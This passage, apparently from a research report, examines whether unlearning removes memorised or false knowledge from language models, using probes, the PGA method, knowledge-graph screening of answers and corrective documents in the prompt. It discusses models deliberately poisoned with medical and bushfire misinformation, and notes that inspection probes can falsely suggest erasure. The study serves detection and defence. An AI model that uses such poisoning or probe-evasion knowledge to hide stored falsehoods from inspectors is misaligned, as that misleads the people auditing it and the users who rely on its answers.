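Researchers can look for hidden knowledge with probes as well as by retraining the model. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tested whether a model's activations still distinguish memorised text after unlearning. They paired memorised passages, such as the opening of a common software licence that Pythia-70M reproduces almost word for word, with paraphrases that the model had not memorised. They trained a probe on some pairs and tested it on another, so the probe could not succeed just by recognising a passage it was trained on.

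They then applied several unlearning methods to Pythia-70M. In the table, suppression is the average fall in the memorised text's log probability per token. Perplexity is measured on other text, and a rise means damage to the model. PGA (probe-geometry alignment) is the researchers' own method.

| Method | Suppression | Perplexity | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 | 93 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.2 | 10,199 | 93 |
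| NPO | 19.0 | 491 | 93 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 285 | 86 |
| "I don't know" training | 1.05 | 241 | 93 |
| PGA | 3.25 | 216 | 100 |

Probe accuracy hardly changed, even when gradient ascent had ruined the model. But this test used only seven pairs of passages, so the best result across several layers can reach 93% by chance about one time in 20. An untrained network also produced more than half of the average difference that Rupa and Andy attribute to memorisation. The table is therefore better evidence of how much unlearning damages the model than of what remains in it afterwards.

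An experiment with a tiny model trained on nine secrets gives clearer evidence. Editing with MEMIT cut the average probability of reciting a secret from 97.8% to less than 0.01%, but the probe still identified every one. Training the model to imitate one that had never seen the secrets cut recitation just as thoroughly and caused almost no other damage, but the probe was still 92% accurate, compared with at most 66% on the model being imitated.

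Two models can therefore give nearly the same outputs while their activations differ. The probe detects only that the model memorised a text, so this doesn't prove that someone could recover the secrets. These experiments also used fixed passages, and a fact learned from many wordings may leave a different trace.

### The cost of stronger methods

PGA finds the direction in each layer that the probe uses to recognise memorised text, then trains the model to remove the difference along that direction. It leaves other directions alone to limit damage. In Pythia-70M, it suppressed three times as much as "I don't know" training and raised perplexity less.

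PGA harmed predictions of ordinary text more in a larger model, Mistral 7B. It lowered the log probability of memorised text by 2.63 per token and that of ordinary text by 0.72, roughly doubling its perplexity.

PGA also did not remove the information from the rest of the activations. It changes the activation at the last token of a passage, and new probes that averaged over all the tokens were still 91–96% accurate in the middle layers of Pythia-70M. A version of PGA trained on these averages reduced a simple probe's accuracy to chance in those layers, but more flexible probes were up to 79% accurate, and the information could still be read from the last layer.

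Only one intervention in the tiny model removed both the recitation and the trace. Rupa and Andy set the vectors of the secret's tokens to zero, so the model could no longer read those tokens. This would be a poor way to remove a false claim about France, because the tokens for "France" and "Lyon" are also needed for true statements.

### How unlearning can reveal what it removed

An unlearning method that suppresses an answer too strongly can make that answer stand out. Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of a forgotten answer and a random wrong one in Llama's middle layers. After unlearning by gradient ascent combined with training on text the model should retain, the forgotten answer was the more probable of the two only about 20% of the time in some layers. If the model had lost the fact, the figure would have been about 50%.

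Someone who suspected unlearning could look for the answer that scores unusually low. With two options, choosing the lower-scoring one would be right about 80% of the time. After SSIUU, the scores were close to 50%, so this trace of unlearning was mostly gone.

The same effect can mislead an inspector who uses a probe. After PGA, a new probe in the last layer of Pythia-70M misclassified every test passage. Its accuracy of 0% looks like successful erasure, but reversing its answers gives 100%, the figure in the table. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting the higher of the accuracy and its reverse. The inspector has to compare that figure with results on shuffled labels, because taking the higher number raises even a useless probe's score above 50%.

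### Screening answers

A developer who can't be sure that a model's weights are free of falsehoods can still check its answers. Alber and colleagues, who poisoned medical models with misinformation, also tested a program that screens answers. It extracts medical statements from an answer as triples and looks for them in a *knowledge graph*, a database of accepted relations between things such as drugs and diseases. It flags the answer if any statement has no match.

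The system caught 91.9% of harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one flagged passage in five was harmless. That share would be higher in ordinary use if harmful answers were rarer than in the test.

Unlike the detectors for edited facts, this system doesn't need access to the weights or a list of suspected falsehoods. But it depends on an accurate, up-to-date database and will flag a true finding that nobody has added yet. It is also less useful in fields without such a database. The false part of the bushfire story, for example, concerned the difference between people facing charges and people under arrest, which few databases record.

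### Overriding a stored falsehood with a document

A trusted document in the prompt can correct an answer without changing the weights. Tian and Rizoiu tested this on the models they had trained on false posts about the Australian bushfires. Without a document, 15 of 36 answers claimed that police had arrested people for arson. When the prompt included a document explaining the different kinds of legal action, none of 12 answers did.

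The explanation did not include the number of people charged, and three of the 12 answers still gave a wrong number. When the prompt supplied the correct numbers in a separate test, the models preferred them in all ten comparisons. A document therefore seems to correct the false details it addresses, but not necessarily others in the same story.

Stating a fact in the prompt also helped one of the poisoned models in Guess the Capital, after correction had restored most of its decisions. The program picked the true capital on 43 of 55 boards without help, on 44 when the prompt contained an irrelevant fact, and on all 55 when it stated the true capital. This was a pilot test of one model, and the researchers did not try it on the models that were guessing after correction.

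Documents can also override correct knowledge. False search results swayed the unmodified model in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, so the method is only as reliable as the source of the documents. It may also be less reliable in heavily edited models, because Anand found that 1,000 edits made a model worse at choosing between its own answer and a passage.

The document also has to reach the prompt. A system may search when someone asks directly about the bushfires or a baking temperature. But if someone asks it to write software for an oven, it may not look up the temperature, and the model will use the one in its weights.
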